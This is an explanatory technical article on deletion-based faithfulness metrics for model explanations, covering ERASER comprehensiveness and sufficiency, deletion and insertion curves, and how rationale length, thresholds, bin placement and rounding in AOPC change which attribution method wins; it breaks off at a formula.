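# Averaging deletion-based faithfulness scores over rationale lengths, and why faithfulness metrics disagree

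## Scoring an explanation by deleting words

Deletion-based faithfulness scores measure how well an explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction matches what the model relied on. To compute one, a researcher removes the parts of an input, such as a text or a photograph, that the explanation marks as important, runs the model again on what is left, and records how far its output falls. A large fall counts in the explanation's favour. Researchers need this indirect test because they have no known correct explanation to compare against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance.

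### A film review and its rationale

A text classifier is a model that takes in a text and outputs a probability for each of several classes. For film reviews the classes are usually "positive" and "negative". Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give a convenient specimen: "This movie is truly innovative although slightly cursory." Suppose that a classifier gives this sentence a probability of 0.90 of being positive. (That number and the other probabilities for example sentences below are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

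An attribution is a list of scores, one per word, for how much each word mattered to the prediction. Here it might give "innovative" 0.50, "truly" 0.12, "cursory" −0.20 and the other words close to zero. A negative score means the word counted against the prediction. Gradient methods compute these scores by measuring how sharply the output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple linear model to the results. Attention methods use weights that the network computes internally for each word. These methods often produce different lists for the same prediction, so researchers want a way to choose between them.

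A rationale is a subset of the input given as the reason for the prediction, often the words with the highest attribution scores. Here, the top two words form the rationale "truly innovative".

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two scores in widest use for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that model $m$ gives to class $j$ on text $x$, where $j$ is the class the model predicted for the full text, and write $r$ for the rationale. Then:

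$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

$x \setminus r$ is the text with the rationale removed. Both formulas subtract the probability on an edited text from the probability on the full text. The edited text is $x \setminus r$ for comprehensiveness and the rationale alone for sufficiency.

Without its rationale, the review becomes "This movie is although slightly cursory". If the probability of "positive" drops from 0.90 to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. If the classifier returns 0.84 when given only the words "truly innovative", sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. Both scores use the probability of "positive", the original prediction, even though the classifier would call the review negative at 0.30. It doesn't matter whether the original prediction was correct, because the aim is to explain what the model did.

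Higher comprehensiveness is better, because removing the words a prediction depends on should lower its probability. For sufficiency, lower scores are better, because those words should support the prediction on their own. A sufficiency of 0.06 means that the two words keep nearly all of the original probability, though people often misread such a low score as meaning the rationale is barely sufficient.

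Either score can be negative. Suppose a poor attribution method had chosen "slightly cursory" as the rationale, and deleting those words had raised the probability to 0.96. Comprehensiveness would be 0.90 − 0.96 = −0.06, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. A negative sufficiency, however, counts in a rationale's favor, because it means the model gives the class a higher probability on the rationale alone than on the whole text. This typically happens because the words left out had lowered that probability. DeYoung and colleagues report a sufficiency of −0.154 for LIME on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

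The comprehensiveness of a rationale equals the sufficiency of all the words outside it, provided that the researcher edits the text in the same way both times. For example, deleting "slightly cursory" leaves the same text as keeping only the other six words, so those six words, as a rationale, have a sufficiency of −0.06. But a rationale and its complement are different explanations, and the two scores can disagree about whether a given rationale is good. Zhou and Shah discuss the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Suppose the full sentence scores 0.98, the sentence without "great" scores 0.97, and the word "great" alone scores 0.93. As a rationale, "great" then has a good sufficiency of 0.05 but a poor comprehensiveness of 0.01, because the other two words of praise are enough for the prediction without it.

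Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace this sort of difficulty to the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently. Explanations that score each part rely on this assumption, and so do the erasure tests for them. Jacovi and Goldberg list it as an assumption the field works with, but decline to endorse it.

Their paper also supplies the standard distinction between faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility, how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges can only measure plausibility, because anyone who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. The two diverge in the ERASER results on film reviews, where attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked (0.417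 against 0.280, where higher means closer agreement), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

That comparison counts in LIME's favour only if comprehensiveness tracks faithfulness, which nobody can observe directly. DeYoung and colleagues offered their two scores as a starting point and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

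### The same idea for images

Researchers studying image classifiers had been doing much the same thing for some years. For an image, an attribution is a heatmap that scores each pixel or small region. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) sorted an image's regions by heatmap score and overwrote them one at a time with random values. Each region was a block of nine by nine pixels, and they overwrote the first 100, or 15.7 per cent of the image. After each step they recorded the classifier's output for the class it had originally predicted. Plotting this output against the amount of the image overwritten gives a perturbation curve.

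"Most relevant first" order, or MoRF, starts with the region that has the highest score, and a good heatmap produces a curve that drops steeply early on. "Least relevant first" order, or LeRF, starts with the lowest-scoring region, and a good heatmap produces a curve that stays high for as long as possible. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines comprehensiveness as deleting words in MoRF order and sufficiency as deleting them in LeRF order.

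The score names "deletion" and "insertion" come from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), whose paper *RISE* also introduced a heatmap method of that name. For the deletion score, they blank out pixels, most important first, until none are left, plot the probability of the class against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve. A small area is good because it means the probability fell quickly. For the insertion score, they start with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

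| Score | What the researcher does | Order of deletion | Number reported | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the rationale and keeps the rest | MoRF | Fall in probability | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the rationale | LeRF | Fall in probability | Lower |
| Deletion | Removes features from the full input, most important first | MoRF | Area under the curve | Lower |
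| Insertion | Adds features to an empty or blurred input, most important first | LeRF, run backwards | Area under the curve | Higher |

Comprehensiveness and the deletion score have opposite signs in the table because comprehensiveness measures the fall in probability, while the deletion score measures the probability that remains. A good explanation should therefore have high comprehensiveness and a low deletion score. Sufficiency and insertion have opposite signs for the same reason.

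The last row reads "run backwards" because adding the most important words to an empty text passes through the same partial texts as deleting the least important words from the full one, in reverse. The match is looser for images. Petsiuk and colleagues insert into a blurred picture but delete to a constant colour, so insertion does not start where deletion ends. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), another paper on heatmaps, argues for trusting deletion more than insertion because deletion starts at the real image and tests the model close to it, whereas insertion starts at an arbitrary blank far from it.

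### Missing evidence or a strange input

All these scores depend on the model's output for unusual inputs. If a classifier was trained on complete reviews, its training data contained nothing like "This movie is although slightly cursory". Some researchers delete words, as Zhou and Shah do, and others replace each word with a placeholder such as a mask symbol, as Edin and colleagues do. Either method can produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the model was trained on. When the probability then falls from 0.90 to 0.30, part of the fall may come from the loss of "truly innovative" and part from the oddity of the remaining text. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) make this objection to comprehensiveness and sufficiency in particular in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*.

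Editing an input can also create evidence that the original did not contain. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the pixels restored to a plain background form an oval, a classifier may predict a balloon. They chose a blurred background for insertion partly because it avoids such sharp outlines.

Hooker and colleagues measured this problem in ResNet-50, an image classifier with 76.68 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New copies of the network trained on images degraded in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels evidently still held most of what a classifier needs, so lost information cannot explain the original network's whole drop in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues therefore propose retraining before every measurement, a method they call ROAR (remove and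 retrain). However, the score then describes a different model from the one whose prediction needed explaining. Retraining also does not settle which attribution method is best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) cautions that ROAR results partly reflect the structure of the data, whatever the quality of the explanation.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, offer a decent reply to the whole complaint. They point out that one particular trained model's output changed because the researcher replaced some words, and that asking what it would have done had such texts been familiar is asking about another model. They still think there is a real problem, which lies in what determines the model's response. For example, if a classifier is trained to judge the sentiment of single words,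 masking the only word makes every explanation depend on the model's output for a bare mask symbol, about which the training data taught it nothing. That output depends largely on the random numbers used to start training and on other settings that nobody meant the explanation to reflect. Hase and colleagues therefore add masked texts to the training data, which changes the scores considerably.

This seems to explain the problem better. The fall in probability is real, but it doesn't always mean that the model learned to use the deleted words as evidence, and the score alone doesn't show when it does.

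### How much to delete, and which score to believe

The example above used a rationale of two words, which is an arbitrary length. With one word or four, both scores would have been different, and another attribution might have scored better. DeYoung and colleagues set the length for each dataset to the average length of its human rationales. They also averaged the scores over several lengths, a summary known as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

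Someone comparing attribution methods must still choose a metric after choosing a length, and different metrics can rank the methods differently. In Petsiuk and colleagues' ImageNet tests, deletion and insertion ranked four heatmap methods in the same order on both networks. On the film reviews in ERASER, however, gradients scored better than attention weights on comprehensiveness (0.142 to 0.129, higher is better) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 to 0.097, lower is better). Both methods used the same model and reviews, and the gaps are small.

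## How long the rationale is: fixed lengths and score thresholds

An attribution gives every word a score, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency require a rationale, so a researcher has to decide how many of the highest-scoring words to include. The table applies five rules to the review "This movie is truly innovative although slightly cursory", in which "innovative" scored 0.50, "truly" 0.12, "cursory" −0.20 and the other words about zero.

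| Rule | Setting used here | Rationale | Same rationale if all scores were ten times larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top k words | k = 2 | truly innovative | Yes |
| Top k per cent | 25 per cent of eight words | truly innovative | Yes |
| Score cut-off | Above 0.20 | innovative | No |
| Share of total attribution | 90 per cent of the positive scores | truly innovative | Yes |
| Length chosen per input | Words that score above average and above both neighbours | innovative | Yes |

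Top k words and top k per cent give a fixed-length rationale, because the researcher sets k in advance for all inputs. A cut-off gives a thresholded rationale, whose length varies with the scores. The length also varies under the share rule. "Innovative" accounts for only 0.50 of the 0.62 positive total, or 81 per cent, so the rationale must also include "truly" to reach 90 per cent.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) say in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the most common choice is to take the top k features. Researchers don't agree on k. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) report in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* that earlier researchers used one or two words, six features, or eleven words (a quarter of the average sentence), while another group took every word that scored above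 0.1.

### The length used in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues set the rationale length for each dataset $d$ to $k_d$, the average length of that dataset's human rationales. They call $k_d$ a "threshold", which is confusing because it is a number of tokens (roughly, words), not a score, and so it produces fixed-length rationales. They use a threshold in the ordinary sense elsewhere in the paper, when they sweep a cut-off over the token scores to measure agreement with human rationales.

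They use $k_d$ because the score then measures how much the prediction changes after deleting as many tokens as people use, on average, for this task. It also takes little compute, since each score needs only one edited text. Deleting tokens one at a time until the prediction flips takes many more runs of the model.

The drawback is that $k_d$ varies widely between datasets. In Evidence Inference, a collection of articles on clinical trials, the average document has 4,761 tokens and people marked 1.34 per cent of the text, or about 64 tokens. In e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the average sentence has 16 tokens and people marked 27.3 per cent, or about four. A comprehensiveness of 0.20 would come from deleting one token in 75 in Evidence Inference, but more than one in four in e-SNLI. Zaman and Belinkov object that this makes scores incomparable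 across datasets, and add that k is hard to choose without human rationales.

The human average also depends on what the annotators were asked to mark. For most film reviews in ERASER, they marked enough evidence to support the label, but not necessarily all of it, and their rationales covered 7.45 per cent of the validation texts. On 50 validation reviews where annotators marked everything relevant, the figure was 19.10 per cent. For Evidence Inference, the corresponding figures were 1.38 and 4.47 per cent. Different instructions could therefore have more than doubled $k_d$ without any change to the model or the attributions.

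The length of human rationales may not be the right length for testing faithfulness. A classifier may rely on a single word where a person would mark a whole sentence, or on fifty scattered words where a person would mark five.

### Why longer rationales usually score better

Take any ranking of the $n$ tokens in a text, let $r_k$ be its top k tokens, and write $m(\varnothing)_j$ for the model's output on an empty text. The scores at the two extremes are then:

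| | k = 0 | k = n |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | $0$ | $m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j$ |
| Sufficiency | $m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j$ | $0$ |

Suppose the classifier gives the full review 0.90 and an empty text 0.50. As the rationale grows from nothing to the whole review, comprehensiveness rises from 0 to 0.40 and sufficiency falls from 0.40 to 0. Both changes are improvements, and even a random ranking of the words would produce them, because the quality of the ranking only affects the scores at lengths in between. Because of this length confound, a rule that selects more tokens usually improves both scores, however good or bad the ranking is.

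Comprehensiveness usually rises and sufficiency usually falls as the rationale grows, but neither has to do so at every step. Deleting "truly innovative" from the review gave a comprehensiveness of 0.60. The score is only 0.40 when the rationale covers the whole review, so it must fall at some point as more words are added. One possible cause is evidence against the prediction. If the rationale grows to include "cursory", deleting it removes a criticism as well as the praise, and the probability of "positive" may recover. Sufficiency can get worse for the same reason. "Truly innovative" on its own gave a probability of 0.84, and adding "cursory" might lower that to 0.70, which would raise sufficiency from 0.06 to 0.20.

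Another cause is that a word's effect depends on the words around it. Suppose "The film is not bad" gets 0.80. Deleting "not" leaves "The film is bad", which might get 0.05, a fall of 0.75. Deleting "bad" as well leaves "The film is", and if that gets 0.50, the fall shrinks to 0.30. Deletion can also produce strange texts that raise or lower the output.

### Cut-offs depend on the scale of the scores

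Top-k selection depends only on the order of the scores, but a threshold also depends on their size, and attribution methods don't share a scale. Attention weights typically add up to one over the whole text, so at most nine words can score above 0.1. In an ERASER film review of average length (774 tokens), the mean weight would be about 0.0013, and a threshold of 0.1 might select nothing. Gradient scores have no fixed total. Kamp and colleagues point out that even within one method, absolute scores tend to be smaller in longer sentences, so the same threshold becomes stricter as the text gets longer.

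With a shared cut-off, differences in rationale length can confound the comparison between methods. If method B ranks the words in the same order as method A but gives them scores ten times as large, the cut-off will often select more words for B. B then tends to get better comprehensiveness and sufficiency, even though the rankings are identical. A researcher could tune a separate cut-off for each method until the average lengths match, but the lengths could still differ on individual texts.

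Setting the threshold as a share of the total attribution removes the problem of units, since multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the shares. However, a method that spreads its scores over many words still gets longer rationales.

There is still a decent case for letting the length vary. Kamp and colleagues note that a fixed k can leave out a token that scored almost as high as the last one included, or include low-scoring tokens just to reach k. But when lengths differ between methods, we can no longer tell from their faithfulness scores which method ranked the tokens better.

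### The winner can change with the length

Equal lengths remove the confound without settling which length to use. Suppose methods A and B rank the tokens of the same text, and deleting their top tokens lowers the probability of the predicted class as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Tokens deleted | Fall with A | Fall with B | Better comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | A |
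| 20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | B |

A's top ten tokens are the most damaging group of ten, and its next ten add only 0.05, while B's second ten add 0.30. If annotators marked ten tokens on average in this dataset, $k_d$ would be 10 and A would score higher. If they had instead marked everything relevant and averaged 20 tokens, B would score higher.

A cut-off could exaggerate the lead of either A or B, even though their two rankings stay the same. If it selected 10 tokens for A and 20 for B, B would lead by 0.60 to 0.40. If it selected 20 for A and 10 for B, A would lead by 0.45 to 0.30.

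Even a simple model can produce a reversal like this. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a credit model in which a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. (The points are log-odds, a rescaled probability.) If an explanation lists credit history first and credit use second, replacing the first factor with a favourable value removes all 4 points, and replacing the second as well removes nothing more. If an explanation lists missed payments and then inquiries, replacing the first factor removes 3 points and replacing both removes 5.5. The first explanation therefore scores higher at a length of one, 4 to 3, but lower at a length of two, 4 to 5.5.

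Shanklin and colleagues use the example for a different purpose, to question how a bank's procedure divides up joint effects. But they hold the length constant by comparing only explanations that name the same number of reasons for refusing credit.

### Setting the length from the scores

Kamp and colleagues choose k separately for each text and method by treating the scores along a sentence as a curve and keeping its peaks. A peak is a token that scores higher than both neighbours and above the sentence's mean. They tested this on e-SNLI with six attribution methods and DistilBERT, a small language model. They kept an average of 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP, which scores words by perturbing the text, and 7.3 for Integrated Gradient, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. Human annotators had highlighted four on average.

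They measured how far methods agreed with one another and with people, and didn't run deletion tests. A variable k improved agreement for Integrated Gradient and a related gradient method compared with a small fixed k, but not compared with a fixed k above five. Rationale length can also confound agreement scores, as it can deletion scores. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), which refines the peak rule, warns that too high a k raises agreement artificially because the methods then share unimportant tokens.

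In a deletion test, the peak rule would delete nearly three more tokens for Integrated Gradient than for Partition SHAP, from sentence pairs that average 21 tokens. It would also tend to break up phrases. In the film review, it selects "innovative" but not "truly", because "truly" is next to a higher-scoring word. This may suit a reader who wants a short highlight, but deleting only part of a phrase can leave some of the evidence in the text.

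### Setting the length by running the model

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, use the model's own output to choose the length. For each text they:

1. score the tokens with an attribution method;
2. mask the top token, then the top two, and so on up to a cap of N tokens, running the model each time;
3. measure how far the probabilities of all the classes have moved from those on the full text;
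4. keep the length at which they moved furthest.

On long texts, they saved time by testing lengths in steps of 2 per cent of the text. Their four datasets were SST (sentences from film reviews), AG (news articles sorted by topic), MultiRC (reading comprehension) and abstracts from Evidence Inference. They capped rationales at 10 per cent of the text for Evidence Inference and 20 per cent for the others, and compared the results with rationales fixed at the maximum length.

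The chosen lengths averaged about 16 per cent on SST and AG, 15 on MultiRC and 7 on Evidence Inference. Most texts in the two datasets with long inputs did not reach the cap, which is good evidence that deleting more tokens doesn't always change the output more. Chrysostomou and Aletras also take the shorter lengths to support their view that some texts need fewer tokens to explain a prediction. But when they doubled the cap, the average length rose from 15.8 to 33.2 per cent on AG, from 15.0 to 29.3 on MultiRC and from 7.5 to 14.7 on Evidence Inference. The chosen length evidently depends heavily on the cap, so it is a poor guide to how many tokens the model needed.

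They compared the two kinds of rationale across six attribution methods, the four datasets, and two ways of picking tokens (separately or as one unbroken span), for 48 comparisons in total. Sufficiency was worse with the chosen length in 42 of them, as expected with shorter rationales. Comprehensiveness was better in 25, by as much as half, and worse in 10. Those 10 are a little odd, because a search that includes the full cap should rarely do worse than the cap. All 10 are on SST and AG, where texts are short and the cap is only a few words, so rounding may be responsible.

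The gains in comprehensiveness are hard to interpret because the search maximises something very close to comprehensiveness. Chrysostomou and Aletras tried four distance measures in step 3, and one of them, the fall in the predicted class's probability, is comprehensiveness itself. Their main results use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of all classes and gave nearly identical scores.

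The effect is clearest on MultiRC, where the search also selected the attribution method and the way of picking tokens for each text. Comprehensiveness, which the search targeted, rose to 0.69, from 0.47 for the best fixed combination. Sufficiency, rescaled so that higher is better, fell to 0.06, from 0.12 for the best fixed combination.

Searching for the best length inflates the score of even a worthless ranking. Suppose a random order of words produces falls of 0.02, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.05 at lengths of one to four. With a fixed length of four, it scores 0.05. If the researcher picks the best length afterwards, the same ranking scores 0.09.

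Shanklin and colleagues rule out this practice inside a metric. Once the explanation is given, their framework doesn't let the metric use the model's score again to select the edited inputs. The rule does allow an earlier search as part of producing the explanation, which is how Chrysostomou and Aletras present theirs. Such a search is a reasonable way to find words whose removal matters, but the resulting comprehensiveness can't also serve as independent evidence that the explanation is faithful. A fairer comparison would apply the same search to every attribution method and to random rankings.

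### Recent approaches to length

*Noiser* (2025), which proposes an attribution method for large language models, uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead of cutting off a rationale. These versions, which Zhao and Aletras developed in 2023, randomly mask parts of each token's internal vector in proportion to the token's score. They therefore use the whole attribution, whereas an ordinary rationale treats all its tokens alike. But the size of the scores matters again, because if one method gives high scores to most of the text, the comprehensiveness test removes more and the sufficiency test keeps more. This can improve both results, as a longer rationale would. *Noiser* adds the two results, so the advantage would not cancel out.

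Length also matters when comparing different kinds of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes explanations made of single tokens, interacting pairs of tokens, and longer spans. Two spans usually cover more text than two tokens, so a deletion test would favour the spans unless it removed the same number of tokens for each explanation of a given input. The researcher would still have to pick that number, and in the example of methods A and B that choice determined which method won, which is one reason to average over several lengths.

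## Averaging over lengths: the area over the perturbation curve

A researcher can avoid picking one length by deleting several different amounts of the input, recording the fall in the model's output each time, and averaging the falls. Samek and colleagues introduced this average, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), for heatmaps. If the output drops early, the curve lies low, and the area between it and the original output level is large.

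### The original formula

Write $f(x^{(0)})$ for the model's output on the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ for the image after a researcher has overwritten its k highest-scored regions, and $L$ for the number of steps. Then:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. Suppose one image is perturbed in three steps, and the outputs are 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The falls from 0.90 are 0, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, which add up to 1.20, and dividing by four gives an AOPC of 0.30. The first fall is always zero because the image is still intact at k = 0.

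Each region covered 0.157 per cent of the image, so overwriting the whole image would have taken about 637 steps. Samek and colleagues stopped at 100 because they cared about the regions that a heatmap ranks highest, and the order of the irrelevant ones doesn't matter. They repeated the random overwriting ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Even with only 100 steps, it took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation to test two configurations on 5,040 images each.

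They compared three kinds of heatmap on three sets of photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network while keeping its total constant, had the highest AOPC on all three. Some of the same researchers had developed this method. Gradient heatmaps came last. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, they did worse than removing regions in random order. On MIT Places, another scene collection, they beat the random order "at least initially", so a method's ranking may depend on when the researcher stops removing regions.

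### ERASER's five bins

DeYoung and colleagues adapted the average to text. Their documents vary greatly in length, so they set the amounts as percentages. To compute comprehensiveness for one text, a researcher:

1. ranks the tokens by attribution score;
2. deletes the top 1 per cent and records the fall in the predicted class's probability;
3. goes back to the full text and does the same for the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent;
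4. adds up the falls and divides.

DeYoung and colleagues call these five amounts bins. Write $\mathcal{B}$ for the set of bins and $r_b$ for all the tokens up to and including bin $b$. Their formula is:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{b=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\left(m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_b)_j\right)$$

The bins are nested, so each rationale contains all the smaller ones. The top 1 per cent of tokens is missing from all five edited texts, while a token ranked between 20 and 50 per cent is missing from only one.

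For sufficiency, the researcher keeps the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent and deletes the rest. The ERASER scores quoted earlier for attention, gradients and LIME are averages over these lengths, not scores at the human length $k_d$.

### Dividing by five or by six

There are five bins, but the sum runs from 0 to 5 and the divisor is six. DeYoung and colleagues don't define bin 0. If it is the undeleted text, as in the image formula, it adds a probability drop of zero and counts as a sixth measurement. Comprehensiveness then can't exceed 5/6, or about 0.83, even if deleting 1 per cent of the text takes the probability from 1 to 0. With 100 steps, the maximum would be 100/101, so the extra zero would hardly matter.

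For sufficiency, bin 0 is a rationale with no tokens, so the text is empty and the fall in probability is usually not zero. In the earlier example, emptying the review lowered the probability by 0.40, so bin 0 adds 0.40/6, or about 0.07, to the sufficiency of every ranking. Setting bin 0 to zero for both scores would lower every ranking's sufficiency by that amount.

These choices change the published numbers but not which attribution method scores best, as long as the researcher treats every method the same way. Dividing by five instead of six multiplies every comprehensiveness score by 1.2, and the term for an empty text is the same for all rankings. If DeYoung and colleagues did include a zero, leaving it out would raise LIME's comprehensiveness on e-SNLI from 0.437 to 0.524.

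Later implementations take a plain mean. Edin and colleagues divide by the number of deletions, and so does the source code of *ferret*, a Python library for comparing attribution methods (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022). Attanasio and colleagues cite ERASER for their AOPC, but they use different lengths, from 10 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and first discard every token with a negative score. A researcher can't convert a ferret score into an ERASER score by multiplying by 5/6, because the two averages come from different edited texts.

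### Bin placement is a weighting

A plain mean gives each bin the same weight, so parts of the curve where the bins are close together have more influence. Three of ERASER's five bins are in the first tenth of the text. The table shows invented falls for two methods, A and B, at all five bins. It also gives each bin's weight in ERASER's mean and in a trapezoidal area, which is the area under straight lines joining neighbouring points.

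| Tokens deleted | Fall with A | Fall with B | Weight in a mean of the five bins | Weight in the area from 0 to 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.30 | 0.02 | 20 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 0.35 | 0.10 | 20 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.40 | 0.30 | 20 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 0.45 | 0.60 | 20 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.50 | 0.90 | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |

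(The intact text, with a fall of zero, has the remaining 1 per cent of the weight in the area.)

The falls add up to 2.00 for A and 1.92 for B, so A scores higher on ERASER's bins whether the divisor is five or six. Suppose the bins were instead at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. If the curves are straight between 20 and 50 per cent, A's falls at the new bins are about 0.40, 0.45, 0.47, 0.48 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.46. B's are 0.30, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.66. B now scores higher, although the model and both attributions are the same. B also has the larger trapezoidal area, at 0.57 compared with 0.44 for A.

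ERASER's spacing concentrates on the top of the ranking, which makes sense because people usually want an explanation to pick out a small part of a text. Lightly edited texts are also closer to those the model was trained on. But choosing these bins means treating a large early fall as more important than a larger fall later on, and a researcher with a different purpose could reasonably choose differently.

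### Rounding in short texts

One per cent of a text shorter than 100 tokens is less than one token. The average e-SNLI text has 16 tokens, so ERASER's bins come to 0.16, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 and 8 tokens, and the formula doesn't specify how to round them. Rounding up deletes 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens, while rounding down deletes 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8.

If the researcher rounds up, the top token alone determines two of the five falls. Rounding down makes two falls zero whatever the attribution, so the mean can be at most 3/5, or 3/6 with the extra zero. For a text of average length, LIME's 0.437 would be close to the 3/6 maximum, but only about half of the 5/6 possible when rounding up with the extra zero.

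Rounding can also change the winner. Suppose two methods produce these falls on a 16-token text (again, the numbers are invented):

| Tokens deleted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall with A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Fall with B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Rounding up gives a mean of 0.38 for A and 0.35 for B. Rounding down gives 0.24 for A and 0.27 for B.

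ferret's code skips a rationale if it contains the same tokens as the previous one, so that no edited text counts twice in a row. Applied to the rounded-up bins, this rule leaves deletions of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens, and B wins by 0.43 to 0.40. The number of terms in the average therefore varies from text to text, although skipping repeats seems sensible. None of this matters much on long documents. In a film review of 774 tokens, for example, the smallest bin has seven or eight tokens, depending on the rounding.

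With short texts, ferret can also be left with no rationale to test, but it still returns a score. It discards tokens with negative scores, so no rationale remains if an attribution scores every token negatively. The code then returns 0 for comprehensiveness and 1 for sufficiency without running the model on any edited text. Attanasio and colleagues demonstrate the library on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!", and one variant of Integrated Gradient gives all seven tokens negative scores. They report its sufficiency as 1.00. The classifier gave the full sentence only a 0.92 probability of being positive, so that probability could not have fallen by 1.00, and the score must be the default. The default is a fair penalty for an attribution that identifies no supporting evidence, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measurement.

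### Keeping k tokens means deleting the rest

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the same five percentages in ERASER, which makes it look as though they test the same amounts of deletion. They don't, because the sufficiency of a rationale equals the comprehensiveness of the words outside it. With $r_k$ for the top k of $n$ tokens and $\bar{r}_k$ for the other $n-k$:

$$\text{sufficiency}(r_k) = m(x)_j - m(r_k)_j = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus \bar{r}_k)_j = \text{comprehensiveness}(\bar{r}_k)$$

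In a text of 100 tokens, ERASER's bins lead to these deletions:

| Bin | Deleted for comprehensiveness | Deleted for sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Top 1 | Bottom 99 |
| 5 per cent | Top 5 | Bottom 95 |
| 10 per cent | Top 10 | Bottom 90 |
| 20 per cent | Top 20 | Bottom 80 |
| 50 per cent | Top 50 | Bottom 50 |

Comprehensiveness uses texts with 1 to 50 per cent of their tokens deleted, and sufficiency uses texts with 50 to 99 per cent deleted. The ranges overlap only at 50 per cent, where each score uses the half of the text that the other deletes.

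DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings, and the results show how much this matters. In a random ranking, the top half is no different on average from the bottom half, so only the amount deleted should affect the fall. If both scores tested the same amounts, a random ranking would get about the same result on each. On e-SNLI, however, random rankings scored 0.081 on comprehensiveness and 0.487 on sufficiency. On film reviews, they scored 0.058 and 0.330. Because the rankings were random, these gaps can't reflect the quality of the explanations.

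This makes disagreements between the two scores harder to interpret. On film reviews, gradients beat attention weights on comprehensiveness but lost on sufficiency. Gradients may be better at finding tokens whose removal hurts the prediction, while attention is better at finding tokens that are enough to support it on their own. But the scores may also disagree because comprehensiveness tested the classifier on nearly intact reviews and sufficiency tested it on reviews reduced to a few words.

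The filter in ferret can also give two explanations different ranges of deletion lengths. On the "great nap" sentence, LIME gave positive scores to only three of the seven tokens, so the program could delete at most those three for comprehensiveness and had to delete at least the other four for sufficiency. Partition SHAP gave positive scores to six tokens, so the program could delete up to six for comprehensiveness. SHAP's comprehensiveness was 0.41 and LIME's was 0.01. Most of that gap probably comes from the choice of tokens, since LIME gave a negative score to both occurrences of "great", but the comparison didn't hold the length constant.

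### Averaging over the full range

One way to give both scores the same range is to delete tokens one at a time until none are left. Edin and colleagues define AOPC like this for an input with $N$ features:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x) - f(x_{(i)})\right)$$

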